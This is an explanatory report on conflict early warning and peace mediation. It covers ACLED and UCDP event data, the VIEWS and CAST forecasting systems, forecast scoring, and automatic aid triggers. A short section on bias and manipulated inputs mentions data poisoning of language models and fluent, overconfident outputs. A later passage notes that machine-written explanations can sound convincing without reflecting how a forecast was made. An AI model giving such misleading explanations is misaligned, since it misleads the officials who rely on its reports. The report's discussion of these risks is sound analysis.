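# Risks of using language models in conflict early warning and peace mediation

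## How conflict early warning and peace mediation work, and where language models enter

Conflict early warning means systematically collecting signs that political violence is coming and passing them to people who can act in time. In peace mediation, a third party works with the consent of the sides in a conflict to help them reach an agreement. Governments have used statistical models for early warning since the 1990s. More recently, analysts, mediators and local peacemakers have begun to use language models. These are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce or classify text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

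Evidence about how reliable statistical forecasting models are doesn't apply to language models, or vice versa. A statistical model uses numbers, such as last month's deaths in each district, to predict another number, such as next month's deaths. Its developers can test it on past years and measure its errors. A language model works with text, and people often use it for tasks with no single right answer to check against, like summarizing a week of radio bulletins or suggesting wording for a ceasefire. A statistical model's good record is therefore no reason to trust a chatbot's view of the same country.

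### From a news report to a decision

In February 2023 an armed group called OLF-Shane stopped a vehicle near Abomsa, in Ethiopia's Oromia region, and abducted an unknown number of people travelling from Adama. The incident is an example in the codebook of ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a non-profit whose researchers code political violence and protest worldwide. A researcher turned a report of the abduction into one row of a table, with the date, coordinates, actors, event type, source, any deaths and a short note. Rows like this are called event data, and most conflict forecasting is based on them.

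Every week, ACLED researchers who know the region and its languages work through a fixed list of sources and code the events they find (ACLED, 2023). They check their own entries, a research manager compares entries across the region, and a final reviewer checks whether people in different regions have applied the rules differently. Software then checks the formatting, and the data go online. ACLED can still correct entries after that. For example, if nobody has claimed an attack, it lists the attacker as an "Unidentified Armed Group" and changes the entry when a name emerges. ACLED now publishes more than 375,000 events a year from over 5,000 sources.

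The other main source is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) limits an event to armed force by an organised actor that causes at least one direct death, so the Abomsa abduction on its own would not appear in UCDP's data. UCDP calls fighting an armed conflict only if one side is a government, the dispute concerns government or territory, and at least 25 people die in battle within a calendar year.

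| | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed for an event | None | At least one |
| Peaceful protests | Included | Left out |
| Attackers nobody can name | Included, as unidentified groups | Mostly left out |
| Deaths, when sources disagree | Lowest reported figure | Low, best and high estimates |
| Main release | Weekly | Yearly |

UCDP also puts out monthly and quarterly "candidate" data between its yearly releases, for users who cannot wait.

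Death counts for the same country can differ greatly between datasets. In *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024) report that ACLED counted 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021, while UCDP counted 28. They attribute the gap to unnamed armed groups, which ACLED counts and UCDP does not. The difference comes from the datasets' rules, not from an error in either figure, so anyone comparing two forecasts for Mexico has to know which dataset each one uses.

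Both sources also depend on somebody reporting the violence. Murphy and colleagues cite research on Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay in which international newspapers reported far fewer protests than national ones, and other work showing that international outlets favour cities over the countryside. A district with no recorded events may be at peace or may have lost its only reporter. ACLED calls death tolls typically the most biased and least accurate part of conflict reporting, and warns that armed groups inflate or hide them for political purposes. Its coders enter 12 when a report mentions "dozens" of dead and 100 for "hundreds", so some of the precise-looking numbers in a forecasting model come from this convention rather than a count. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2026), co-written by UCDP staff, describes the bias in the underlying reports as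 likely but of unknown extent.

Language models can first enter the process at coding. Coding was automated before language models existed, with mixed early results. Murphy and colleagues describe how Phoenix, a machine-coded dataset, recorded Zimbabwe and the United States as being in conflict because of an article about a hippopotamus attack at Victoria Falls. Another dataset, ICEWS, rated 25 events between the United States and Iran in June 2019 as comparable in severity to nuclear war, though most were verbal exchanges. A modern language model would probably code the hippopotamus article correctly, but the errors it is more likely to make are harder to spot, such as labelling a killing as a battle when the dead were unarmed.

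ACLED and UCDP have so far kept people in charge of their event data. At UCDP, software retrieves and filters reports and runs over 50 automatic tests, but Högbladh notes that only a human coder may change an entry. In his talk *Assessing Challenges* (2025), Tom Hart, who runs data collection at ACLED, listed cost, disappearing local sources and competition from faster AI-driven datasets as pressures on this way of working. He said that ACLED had added automated tagging and targeted collection of source material to save its researchers' time. GDELT Cloud offers an automated alternative, described in its guide *What is Conflict Data?*, in which software generates event records from clusters of news stories. The records follow ACLED's categories, but ACLED's researchers have no part in producing them.

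A statistical model then makes the forecast. It learns from past event data, usually together with slower-changing facts about each country, such as how democratic or unequal it is, and estimates an outcome such as deaths per month. Murphy and colleagues trace the field to the Correlates of War project of 1963 and credit much of its revival to the Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars that began advising the US government under the CIA in 1994. By the 2010s researchers were using machine-learning methods that combine the results of many decision trees. VIEWS, which draws on UCDP's death counts, and CAST, ACLED's own alert system, are two systems of this kind. Some statistical models also use news text, but they first turn it into numbers, such as how much space each topic takes up.

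Anyone can also ask a language model for a forecast, such as how likely fighting is in a given country next month, and get an answer. Murphy and colleagues considered research on this use to be at an early stage in 2024. They cite a finding that groups of language models beat groups of human forecasters in tournaments. This is encouraging, but doing well across a tournament's questions is a different skill from predicting the start of a war.

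People have to turn forecasts and indicators into warnings. *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022) examined eleven systems and laid out how this should happen. When a forecast or indicator crosses a threshold agreed in advance, an analyst writes a short brief in a set format, and someone the decision-makers find credible delivers it. The decision-makers discuss the brief, perhaps with a menu of possible responses, and decide whether to act. If they do, staff on the ground plan the action with local partners.

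In the European Union's early warning system, human judgement plays a large part between the model's output and the decision. According to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2020), the process starts with a statistical index of the probability and intensity of conflict. Analysts add open-source and intelligence material, regional and thematic experts comment, and senior managers then pick the priority countries for a shared assessment and follow-up. They have picked five or six a year since 2014, according to a staff document from the Council of the EU. The connection between warning and action is weak, and EUISS (2024), the EU's own security think tank, still wanted it strengthened. Rwanda in 1994 is the standard example of what can happen when warning and action are poorly connected. Murphy and colleagues quote an evaluation that found the UN poorly organised to collect and analyse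 the ample evidence of what was coming, and they add that actors who do see a war coming sometimes fail to respond.

Language models have the most obvious appeal in this part of the chain, because the work is reading and writing. A model can translate local reports, condense hundreds of them into a page, draft the brief and answer an official's follow-up questions. It can do all this even in an office that has no statistical forecast.

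### Why most alarms about new wars are false

Predicting that a violent place will stay violent is fairly easy. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, found that systems with different settings overlap a good deal in the countries they rank as most at risk. Some of that agreement may arise because countries already at war are easy to identify as high-risk. Predicting onset, the start of violence in a place that had been at peace, is harder. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic and would remain even with a good model.

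A hypothetical model is tested on 1,000 country-months, each covering one country for one month. A new war starts in 20 of them, so the base rate, meaning how often the event happens before anyone considers particular evidence, is 2%. The model correctly flags 16 of those 20 months, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. This means 49 of its 65 alarms are false.

- Precision, the share of alarms that were right, is 16/65, or 0.25.
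- Recall, the share of real events that the model caught, is 16/20, or 0.80.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.25 × 0.80 / (0.25 + 0.80), or 0.38. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two figures. An ordinary average would give a more flattering 0.52.

The model wrongly flags only one peaceful month in twenty, but peaceful months outnumber the others by nearly fifty to one, so it raises 49 false alarms and only 16 correct ones. If 200 of the 1,000 months saw a new war, the same model would catch 160 of them and wrongly flag 40 peaceful months, and its precision would be 0.80. At the 2% base rate, its developers would have to cut the false alarms from 49 to 16, while keeping all 16 correct alarms, to make half the alarms right.

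Accuracy, the share of months that a model gets right, hides the problem. This model's accuracy is 94.7%, which is lower than the 98% that a program would score by never raising an alarm.

The alarms can still help an analyst choose which countries to read about this week. Each one raises the estimated chance of a new war from 2% to about 25%, while a month with no alarm carries a chance of about 0.4%. That is weak evidence for a minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy. Murphy and colleagues recommend roughly the analyst's use, as an aid to analysis and a way to notice conflicts that nobody expected.

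Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. These models also need to be well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the model gave each of its 65 alarms a 25% probability, it would be well calibrated, because war followed 16 of them, about a quarter. If it gave each alarm 80%, its precision, recall and F1 would be exactly the same, but its probabilities would be badly wrong. A model that gave every country a 2% probability every month would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but useless. Readers can also mistake a recall of 80% for an 80% chance that an alarm is right.

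### From first contacts to a monitored agreement

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) describes mediation as voluntary throughout. The mediator's team usually begins quietly, by studying the conflict, mapping who has a stake in it and making informal contacts, which let a party explore mediation without committing to it. The sides may hold "talks-about-talks" to settle the ground rules. In the talks themselves, the mediator is usually fairly free to decide procedure but has less control over substance, and may consult women's groups, civil society and the wider public as well as the armed parties.

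The text being drafted can be anything from a ceasefire to a comprehensive peace agreement. The United Nations advises precise wording, because the parties will have to renegotiate every vague point during implementation. The text should also provide for monitoring and for settling disputes, which people other than the mediator often handle.

Parties can consent to mediation in stages or through back channels, and can withdraw consent later, for instance when an armed group splits. Confidentiality helps mediators win consent. If a concession that a commander suggests in private leaks, the commander may face rivals at home and will not suggest another. Impartiality means treating all sides fairly and having no material interest in the outcome, and even perceived bias can damage a process. An impartial mediator can still uphold principles. A UN mediator, for example, cannot endorse an amnesty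 for genocide and should make such limits clear to the parties.

Several stages of this work involve large amounts of text. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. It lists information synthesis, translation, scenario exploration and monitoring after an agreement as tasks where AI could help. Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), based on roundtables with practitioners and technology companies, adds generating options for the parties to consider. A language model could do most of these tasks, and could also advise a negotiator or draft clauses. Ceasefire monitoring may need different tools, such as software that analyses satellite images.

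Each of these jobs affects one of the mediator's obligations. Notes from a private meeting may leave the mediator's control when somebody pastes them into a company's chatbot. A translation that adopts one side's name for a disputed town is no longer impartial. The parties consented to a particular mediator and may not know that software is summarising what they say. The United Nations also wants mediators to help the parties generate their own ideas and claim credit for what they agree, and a compromise proposed by a chatbot fits poorly with that aim.

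Atalan and colleagues conclude that AI should support work that the mediator controls and should not replace the mediator's judgement. Dialogue Action goes further and questions whether most talks lack better answers. It describes negotiation as a conversation between people who fear each other, and argues that a tool that hurries them towards an optimal solution may damage the relationship that any settlement depends on. Both works report the views of experienced people, which help in choosing what to test but do not show how well any particular tool performs.

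### Bias, manipulated inputs and overconfident outputs

Bias is a consistent lean for or against a group, a place or a side. It can enter through event data that miss rural killings, or through the text a language model learned from. The Belfer Center's *Re-Programming Peace* lists reinforcing historical biases as a risk of using AI in conflict resolution. In early warning, bias can cause warnings to miss a threatened community. In mediation, even a slight bias can make one side walk out.

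People can plant false or altered material in an early-warning system's inputs to change its output. Early-warning staff knew of this problem before language models, and Sweijs and Teer recommend trusted advisers with local knowledge as one defence. They also favour keeping warnings confidential so that hostile actors cannot respond to them. When a system uses a language model, manipulators can also target the data from which the model learns. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Peace in the Age of AI* (2026), a report on an expert webinar, singles out this "data poisoning" as especially difficult because a system's behaviour may change without its user noticing.

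An overconfident output states more certainty than the evidence supports. With a statistical model, an analyst can check the stated probabilities against what happened. A language model may give only a fluent paragraph with no probability. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, makes that paragraph harder to question. A summary can also reduce UCDP's low, best and high estimates of deaths in a battle to a single figure, so the official who reads it cannot tell that the sources disagreed.

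## VIEWS and CAST, two statistical forecasting systems in use

VIEWS and CAST publish regular forecasts of political violence around the world. VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, estimates how many people will die in armed conflict in each of the next 36 months. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run it. CAST, ACLED's Conflict Alert System, estimates how many violent events each province will see over roughly the next five and a half months.

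VIEWS and CAST are statistical systems, and the published descriptions of their working models include no language model. PRIO (2025) called VIEWS "AI-driven" in a press release. The term is fair for a system built on machine learning, but a reader who associates AI with ChatGPT could easily mistake VIEWS for a system that uses a language model.

### How VIEWS makes a forecast

Each month's forecast starts with UCDP's death counts, using provisional "candidate" data for the latest months. Software then adds up the deaths by month for each country worldwide and for each square of a grid that so far covers only Africa and the Middle East. The squares are about 55 by 55 km near the equator.

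VIEWS combines these counts with other facts about each place, such as its political institutions, economy, geography and climate. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a progress report to one of its funders, adds that the inputs include ACLED's event data, infant mortality and an index of women's political power.

VIEWS merges the outputs of a set of sub-models into one forecast, called an ensemble. According to the documentation published with its code, each sub-model pairs a group of related variables with a particular algorithm. Hegre, Allansson and colleagues (2019), in *ViEWS*, the article that introduced the system, explain that each sub-model represents either a theme from conflict research or a particular statistical approach. The idea is that sub-models built in different ways make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out.

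VIEWS gives an expected number of deaths for each place and month. According to PRIO's *VIEWS* project page, it also gives the probability that deaths will pass a set threshold. The current headline figures cover only state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government, so they exclude deaths from a militia's massacre of villagers or a war between two drug cartels.

Past violence is by far the most useful input. Von der Maase (2025), who works on VIEWS at PRIO, gives two reasons in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*. Most other inputs change slowly, or researchers measure them only once a year, so they can't explain why next month should differ from this one. Monthly deaths change quickly, and they also reflect things nobody measures directly, such as a failing ceasefire or the collapse of a local authority. Von der Maase built a neural network that learns from UCDP's death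 records alone, and it beat earlier published models on data from 2016 to 2018.

This reliance on past violence makes VIEWS better at following known conflicts than at spotting new ones. It can also make VIEWS predict violence over too wide an area around a known conflict. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a rival model called ShapeFinder, compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, and ShapeFinder predicted that many in eight. Only seven squares reached that level. The VIEWS map looked much like the previous year's violence spread over neighbouring squares. The difference between 19 squares and seven would matter to an aid agency deciding which roads to avoid. This is a single example from the developers of a competing model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

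### What the prediction challenge found

Most conflict forecasts have given one number for each place and month. A single number leaves out a lot when nearly all the data are zeros. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report that the share of zeros is 87% for country-months and 99% for grid squares. In an example similar to theirs, one forecast gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, while another gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first includes a small chance of a very large number of deaths.

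The VIEWS team therefore invited other researchers to forecast a probability for each possible death toll. Thirteen teams sent in 24 sets of forecasts. The teams first forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. They then forecast the period from July 2024 to June 2025, which had not yet happened, using data up to April 2024. Their methods ranged from simple summaries of each country's history to neural networks, and one team used topics drawn from news articles.

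The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If *F(x)* is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, and *y* is the number who actually died, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F(x)* − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

where 1{*x* ≥ *y*} equals 1 when *x* is at least *y*, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast is a single number, its score is just the size of its error.

Hegre and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. Lower scores are better. If nobody dies, A scores 0.1² × 101, or 1.01, and B scores 0.5² × 120, or 30. If 101 people die, A scores 81.81 and B again scores 30. Averaged over one month of each kind, B scores better, with 30 to A's 41.41, because A gave a 90% chance of no deaths in the month when 101 people died. With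 nine peaceful months for each violent one, A would score better, averaging 9.09 to B's 30.

The organisers also scored some very simple rules, to see what the teams had to beat. These are the country-level results:

| Rule | Average CRPS, 2018–2023 | CRPS, 2023 only |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 53.54 |
| Repeat each country's latest month | 158.16 | 678.96 |
| Treat each country's last 12 months as equally likely ("Conflictology") | 49.36 | 50.36 |
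| Draw random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.17 | 52.72 |

A forecast that repeated the latest month's figures did very badly for 2023. Its data ended in October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was extremely deadly, and a ceasefire followed within days. The forecast missed the end of that war, and projecting October's figures across all of 2023 probably explains most of the error.

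For grid squares, predicting no deaths anywhere scored 0.45, matching the best of the other simple rules. Violence is so rare at that scale that it is hard to achieve a lower average error, although a forecast that never predicts deaths is useless as a warning.

In February 2025, with several months of the live forecast period left, PRIO reported that Conflictology, a rule that takes one line to describe, was leading the rankings for both countries and grid squares. It was ahead of every team's model, including some elaborate neural networks. At country level, a model that tracks how countries move between states of conflict was close behind.

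Conflictology can't warn of a new war, because it gives any country with no deaths in the past 12 months a 100% chance of having none next month. It could still lead the ranking because the main score depends so heavily on the largest wars. When the organisers scored a forecast of no deaths anywhere, Ethiopia and Ukraine accounted for nine of its ten worst results. If 30 people died in a country where every forecast had predicted no deaths, averaging across about 190 countries and 12 months would mean the miss added only about 0.013 to a score of about 50. The score works well for comparing forecasts of how many people will die in known wars, but it is barely affected by whether a model predicted a small new one.

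The organisers had other measures that depend less on the biggest death tolls. One is the probability a forecast gave to the range containing the true number, such as 26 to 50 deaths. The challenge also had a scoring committee, with members from the German foreign ministry and the forecasting community, to judge the models on more than their numbers.

More complex models may still help. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* that their model predicted deaths substantially better than the official VIEWS forecasts from one to twelve months ahead. The model uses "attention", a technique that language models also use to weigh different parts of their input, but its input is monthly conflict data rather than text. Its short-range accuracy came mostly from data on recent violence in the same place and nearby, and slow-changing facts about a country added little.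 The better scores are therefore mainly evidence that the model better tracks violence that has already started.

### How CAST counts coming events

CAST forecasts events instead of deaths, so an attack that kills nobody counts as much as one that kills fifty. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes three types of event: battles, explosions and other remote violence, and violence against civilians. Each week CAST publishes forecasts for the next six four-week periods, for every province, every country and the world as a whole.

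CAST's training data go back to January 2018. Most inputs come from ACLED's own records, such as recent violence in the province and its neighbours, which kinds of armed group are active, and any peace agreements in the past six months. The model also uses population, infant mortality and political institutions as background, and a time trend to capture seasonal patterns.

The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether a province had more than ten battles last month. Boosting builds trees one after another, with each new tree trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. ACLED trains the trees with a Tweedie objective, a measure of error suited to provincial conflict data, in which most counts are zero and a few are very high.

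CAST makes separate forecasts for provinces, countries and the world, and these don't necessarily add up. Suppose it forecasts 40, 25 and 15 battles in a country's three provinces, 80 in all, but 90 for the country. A step called reconciliation changes the figures as little as possible to make them agree. If every figure counted equally, each province's forecast would rise by 2.5 and the country's would fall by 2.5, making both totals 87.5. CAST gives the figures different weights, so its adjustments can differ. Reconciliation also makes the forecasts for the three types of event add up to the forecast for all organised violence.

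In the last step, ACLED calculates a low and a high scenario from the model's past errors. It reruns the model on earlier periods, without the data that came later, and records how far each forecast was from the real count. If the real count for a province fell between 12 events below the forecast and 30 above it in 95% of those reruns, a new forecast of 50 would get a range of 38 to 80. ACLED then smooths the ranges from one period to the next.

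The weakness of this method is that a peaceful province has almost no past errors. If there has been no violence there since 2018, the forecasts will have been close to zero and nearly always right, so the range around the next forecast will be very narrow. A user could read that narrow range as a sign of safety, when it only means that forecasts for the province have been accurate so far.

ACLED publishes accuracy metrics for its earlier forecasts with each weekly update, but its methodology includes no overall figure, such as the average error or the share of real counts that fell within the forecast ranges. The dashboard shows each forecast beside the area's average over a period that the user chooses, so the same forecast can look like an increase compared with the past year and a decrease compared with the past three months.

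| | VIEWS | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Deaths in state-based conflict | Number of violent events of three types |
| Source of the counts it predicts | UCDP | ACLED |
| How far ahead | 1 to 36 months | Six four-week periods |
| Smallest area | 55 by 55 km squares, in Africa and the Middle East | Provinces, worldwide |
| New forecasts | Monthly | Weekly |
| Uncertainty | Probability of passing a threshold of deaths | Low and high scenarios |

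The two systems' forecasts for a country can move in opposite directions without either being wrong. If an army stops shelling towns and starts raiding many villages, killing few people in each, CAST's count can rise while VIEWS's count falls.

### The forecast for 2026 and the war with Iran

In late 2025 PRIO published a VIEWS forecast of the countries with the most battle deaths in 2026. Three of the top entries came with figures for 2025:

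| | Forecast for 2026 | Recorded in 2025 at the time of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28,300 | 59,600 |
| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | About 14,000 (January to October) |
| Sudan | 4,300 | About 7,200 |

Pakistan and Nigeria came next, with forecasts of 2,000 and 1,900 deaths. Ethiopia and Somalia followed with 1,800 and 1,700, and Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso completed the top ten with 1,200 to 1,400 each.

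The forecasts for the three largest wars are about half to three-fifths of the deaths already recorded in 2025. PRIO explains that the model allows for the possibility that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza will end, and that VIEWS forecasts tend to be too low. The October 2025 ceasefire also lowered the Gaza forecast. The published numbers are averages over many possible futures, and can therefore be unlikely outcomes themselves. If a war had an even chance of killing 60,000 people next year or ending at once, the average would be 30,000, which is far from either outcome. An agency planning hospital supplies for Ukraine would do better to consider what happens if the war continues.

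The forecast for Sudan more than doubled within a month. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, called it a warning bell for anyone working on the country. The change also shows how much a year-long forecast can depend on the latest month of data.

UCDP's final counts for 2026 aren't due until 2027, so nobody can fully score the forecast yet. PRIO points out that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. These figures would be more informative alongside a simple baseline, such as the previous year's list. That list would also get several countries right, because the deadliest wars often last for years.

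Iran was not in the top ten. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with it, and the Belfer Center's *The Iran War* describes a conflict that kept escalating during negotiations and severely disrupted energy supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. The published ranking therefore gave no warning of one of the most important wars of the year, though VIEWS may have given Iran a raised probability further down the list. The update that VIEWS released on 26 February, two days before the war, is a better test because it contains an estimate for every country.

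PRIO's list of inputs for VIEWS covers past violence, society and the economy, climate, geography and institutions. It doesn't include troop movements, ultimatums or the state of negotiations, which were the main signs of this war, so there is reason to expect that VIEWS would miss it.

A warning did come before the war, from ACLED analysts who monitor the region rather than from CAST. In a question-and-answer article, they said that war was not certain but that the risk was "exceptionally high". They pointed to the largest American military build-up in the region since 2003 and to Washington's demands in talks.

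### Raleigh's case against prediction

In ACLED's *Early warning and fundamentals*, written in April 2025, the organization's head, Clionadh Raleigh, describes testing forecasters by asking them what causes conflict and whether the US will attack Iran. She argues that nobody can answer either question without a view of what drives the people involved, and that a model has no such view. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the full war followed in 2026.

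Raleigh wants the field to stop pretending that it can accurately predict conflict. She argues that no model has produced a surprising finding about where wars happen. A casual observer could guess that India and Pakistan would fight again soon, and planners would get more from knowing where India might strike, how, and what response both sides would accept as enough. She thinks that exact timing is mostly out of reach. People wrongly predicted the death or overthrow of Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, for almost 30 years. She also suspects that long-range forecasts are a convenient distraction for institutions that don't know what will happen next week.

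Her alternative is close monitoring by people who know the place. They would ask who has just lost a job, which politicians have links to militias, how armed groups fund themselves and what constrains them. Small events such as a defection or an assassination can change the course of a conflict, and she thinks seeing how requires local knowledge.

Hegre and colleagues write that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of violence in peaceful places. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than always predicting no change. Hegre also describes the 2026 figures as best estimates that diplomacy or outside intervention could overturn.

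Hegre and colleagues, however, argue that a single expected number is least informative just before a new war, because peace is still the most likely outcome in any month. A forecast that covers the full range of outcomes could show a small but alarming chance of disaster without specifying the month. This would answer Raleigh's objection about timing, but only if the models can assign higher risk to the peaceful countries that are in more danger. The challenge's early results don't show that they can, since the leading rule gave every recently peaceful country the same zero chance.

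VIEWS offers a possible counterexample to the claim that models never reveal anything new. Hegre and colleagues reported in 2019 that its forecasts drew attention to new conflicts in southern Cameroon and northern Mozambique, as well as to Africa's established wars. Fighting in southern Cameroon and northern Mozambique had already begun before the forecasts of October 2018, so the system had not predicted its onset. It had identified young conflicts that were likely to last, which is useful to an aid agency.

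Raleigh's distinction between prediction and warning is also not entirely clear. She counts CAST as warning because it looks only a few months ahead and relies on well-evidenced patterns. But CAST is a statistical model that learns mostly from past events, and it has the same difficulty with peaceful provinces as VIEWS has with peaceful countries, though its short horizon reduces the difficulty.

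Her confidence in monitoring is also hard to check. ACLED's analysts were right about Iran, but one success is little evidence of their precision. To measure that, someone would have to collect every warning in which they called a risk exceptionally high and count how many were followed by war. VIEWS publishes forecasts that anyone can score. Analysts' warnings rarely come in a form that can be scored, so the available evidence can't show which approach is better at predicting new wars. For Iran, an official who read only the published VIEWS ranking would have been worse prepared than one who read ACLED's analysis.

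### Who uses the forecasts

PRIO says that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning. PRIO rarely learns how they use it, because the subject is politically sensitive. Several organisations that work in crises include the forecasts in the information they give decision-makers, but PRIO cannot tell how much difference this makes. In 2025 more than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS data over 5,500 times from a platform run by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office.

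These facts show interest in the forecasts but give very little evidence of their effect. Nobody outside a ministry can tell whether a forecast changed a decision, confirmed one that officials had already made, or went unread. The people who built the model would probably also never hear about misuse, such as an official taking a low forecast to mean that a country was safe.

Some cooperation has been more open. VIEWS staff ran an online session for about a dozen people working on the Yemen peace process, including staff of the UN envoy's office, on how forecasts might support their work. Germany's foreign ministry paid for the prediction challenge. Canada's defence department and armed forces have a similar contest, for which VIEWS prepared the training data. The contest also calls for machine-generated explanations of the forecasts. Language models could well be used for this, because they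 are good at writing readable explanations, but an explanation can sound convincing even if it doesn't reflect how the forecasting model produced its forecast.

People in the countries the forecasts cover have had little part in making them. PRIO rates the involvement of local and national actors as "slight", the second-lowest score on its funder's scale.

PRIO reports that a VIEWS database from 2020–21 became extremely hard to maintain, especially after some staff changes. It also can't support worldwide forecasts for grid squares without extensive rewriting. The team has since rebuilt the software that produces its forecasts, but the work cost more than expected and delayed a planned forecast of how many people will need aid. Governments are relying on a research project funded by short-term grants, so a gap in funding could damage their early warning as much as a bad model could.

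ACLED's methodology does not list CAST's users, but Raleigh's essay suggests that she has in mind leaders of international organisations and foreign ministries who have to decide where to put their resources over the next six months to a year.

### Forecasts that release aid money

In all these uses, somebody reads the forecast and decides what to do. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is working with VIEWS on an arrangement in which a forecast could automatically trigger funding.

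Aid agencies already do this for natural hazards and call it anticipatory action. They agree in advance on a threshold, a plan and a budget, and release the money when a forecast crosses the threshold. In *FSFC*, Torero Cullen, the FAO's chief economist, gives an example from Bangladesh, where 23,000 families received $53 each about a week before the 2020 floods. The article also describes a planned fund that would extend the method to other causes of hunger, including war.

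FAO's *The Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crisis Facility* says the fund is seeking an initial $100 million. About half would be a cash reserve for fairly frequent crises, and the rest would buy reinsurance against rare and severe ones. The insurance would be parametric, meaning it pays out when a measured index passes an agreed level, without anyone first assessing the damage. In Torero Cullen's article, the trigger for cyclones in Haiti is a storm of category 3 or above that affects more than 500,000 people. Six storms between 1963 and 2016 would have met it.

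VIEWS is to develop a similar index for conflict. According to VIEWS, the index would identify spikes in violence that could trigger payments before a food crisis becomes a famine. The FAO would also show VIEWS forecasts in a "situation room" that monitors threats to food supplies. In February 2026, PRIO said the fund had not launched and the work was still at the research stage. VIEWS reports that von der Maase presented preliminary research on the triggers on 20 April at a conference at the FAO's headquarters in Rome.

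Aid for a war usually arrives after people have fled or missed a planting season. Automatic payments are appealing because they can arrive sooner, without waiting for donors to agree. Torero Cullen presents the removal of human discretion as an advantage. For a cyclone it mostly is, because satellites can measure the wind and the prospect of a payment can't change the storm.

Conflict is a harder case. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Assessing the technical feasibility of conflict prediction for anticipatory action* notes that OCHA's earlier pilots covered only climate events and disease. Insecurity Insight's *Anticipatory Action and Conflict* singles out the difficulty of predicting human behaviour. The evidence that early action saves money also comes largely from natural hazards. Torero Cullen puts its benefits at about seven times its costs, but this ratio depends on warnings usually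 being right, and nobody has shown that it would hold for wars.

The shortage of data is one obstacle. The fund plans to use reinsurance for events that happen less than once in 25 years, but the UCDP records that von der Maase uses begin in 1990, so a typical country will have had only one or two such events. That is very little data for setting a threshold or a fair price for insurance.

The index would also depend on reported deaths. Armed groups already exaggerate or hide casualties for political reasons, and linking a payment to the count would add a financial reason. If the last reporter leaves a district, the index could stay low while the killing gets worse.

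A false alarm sends money to a place where the violence doesn't come, which may not be a great loss if the people there are poor and hungry anyway. Missing a war is worse, because the insurance would pay late or not at all, and an agency that had come to depend on it might have no other money ready. This could happen when war starts in a previously peaceful country, since an index built mainly on past violence may not rise until the fighting is well under way. A payment based on recorded deaths would be more reliable than one based on a forecast, but would lose some of the time the scheme is meant to gain.

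OCHA's data team has discussed using VIEWS forecasts for automatic alerts about rising risk. The World Food Programme is developing its own early-warning system for conflict and displacement, which it says combines several forecasting models. An alert that prompts an analyst to look at a country needs much less accuracy than a contract that pays out automatically, and the results so far support using forecasts for alerts much more than for automatic payouts.

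## Forecasts drawn from news and social media, and how they can be manipulated

VIEWS and CAST learn mostly from past violence, so they have little relevant data for a country that has been at peace for years. Newspapers can report arrests, rallies and troop movements before anyone dies, and people may start threatening each other online. Several research groups have therefore tried to forecast violence from text. However, almost anyone can publish text, including people who want a forecast to be wrong.

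### ConflictForecast and the news

ConflictForecast is a public website that has released monthly forecasts since July 2021. According to *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), it uses about five million articles from the New York Times, the Economist, the Associated Press, LatinNews and BBC Monitor, which supplies about 70% of them. An article counts towards a country if the country or its capital is named in the title or opening paragraph.

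A topic model then groups words that tend to occur together into 15 topics, without being given any information about which topics matter for war. It describes each article as a mixture of these topics. Averaging the mixtures over a country's articles for a month gives 15 percentages, one for each topic. The topic model is a statistical method that uses counts of words and short phrases, not a language model.

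The percentages are smoothed over time, with each month counting 0.8 times as much as the month after it. If every month brings the same amount of text, the latest month makes up a fifth of the total. A topic that jumps from 10% to 30% of a country's coverage in one month therefore raises the smoothed figure only from 10% to 14% that month.

These figures go into a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. One version of the forecast uses only the text and the country's population, while the combined version adds the country's record of violence. Mueller and Rauh found that the trees tend to sort countries by conflict history before using the topics, so the same news can lead to a different risk estimate for a country with a recent war. Some topics lower the estimated risk.

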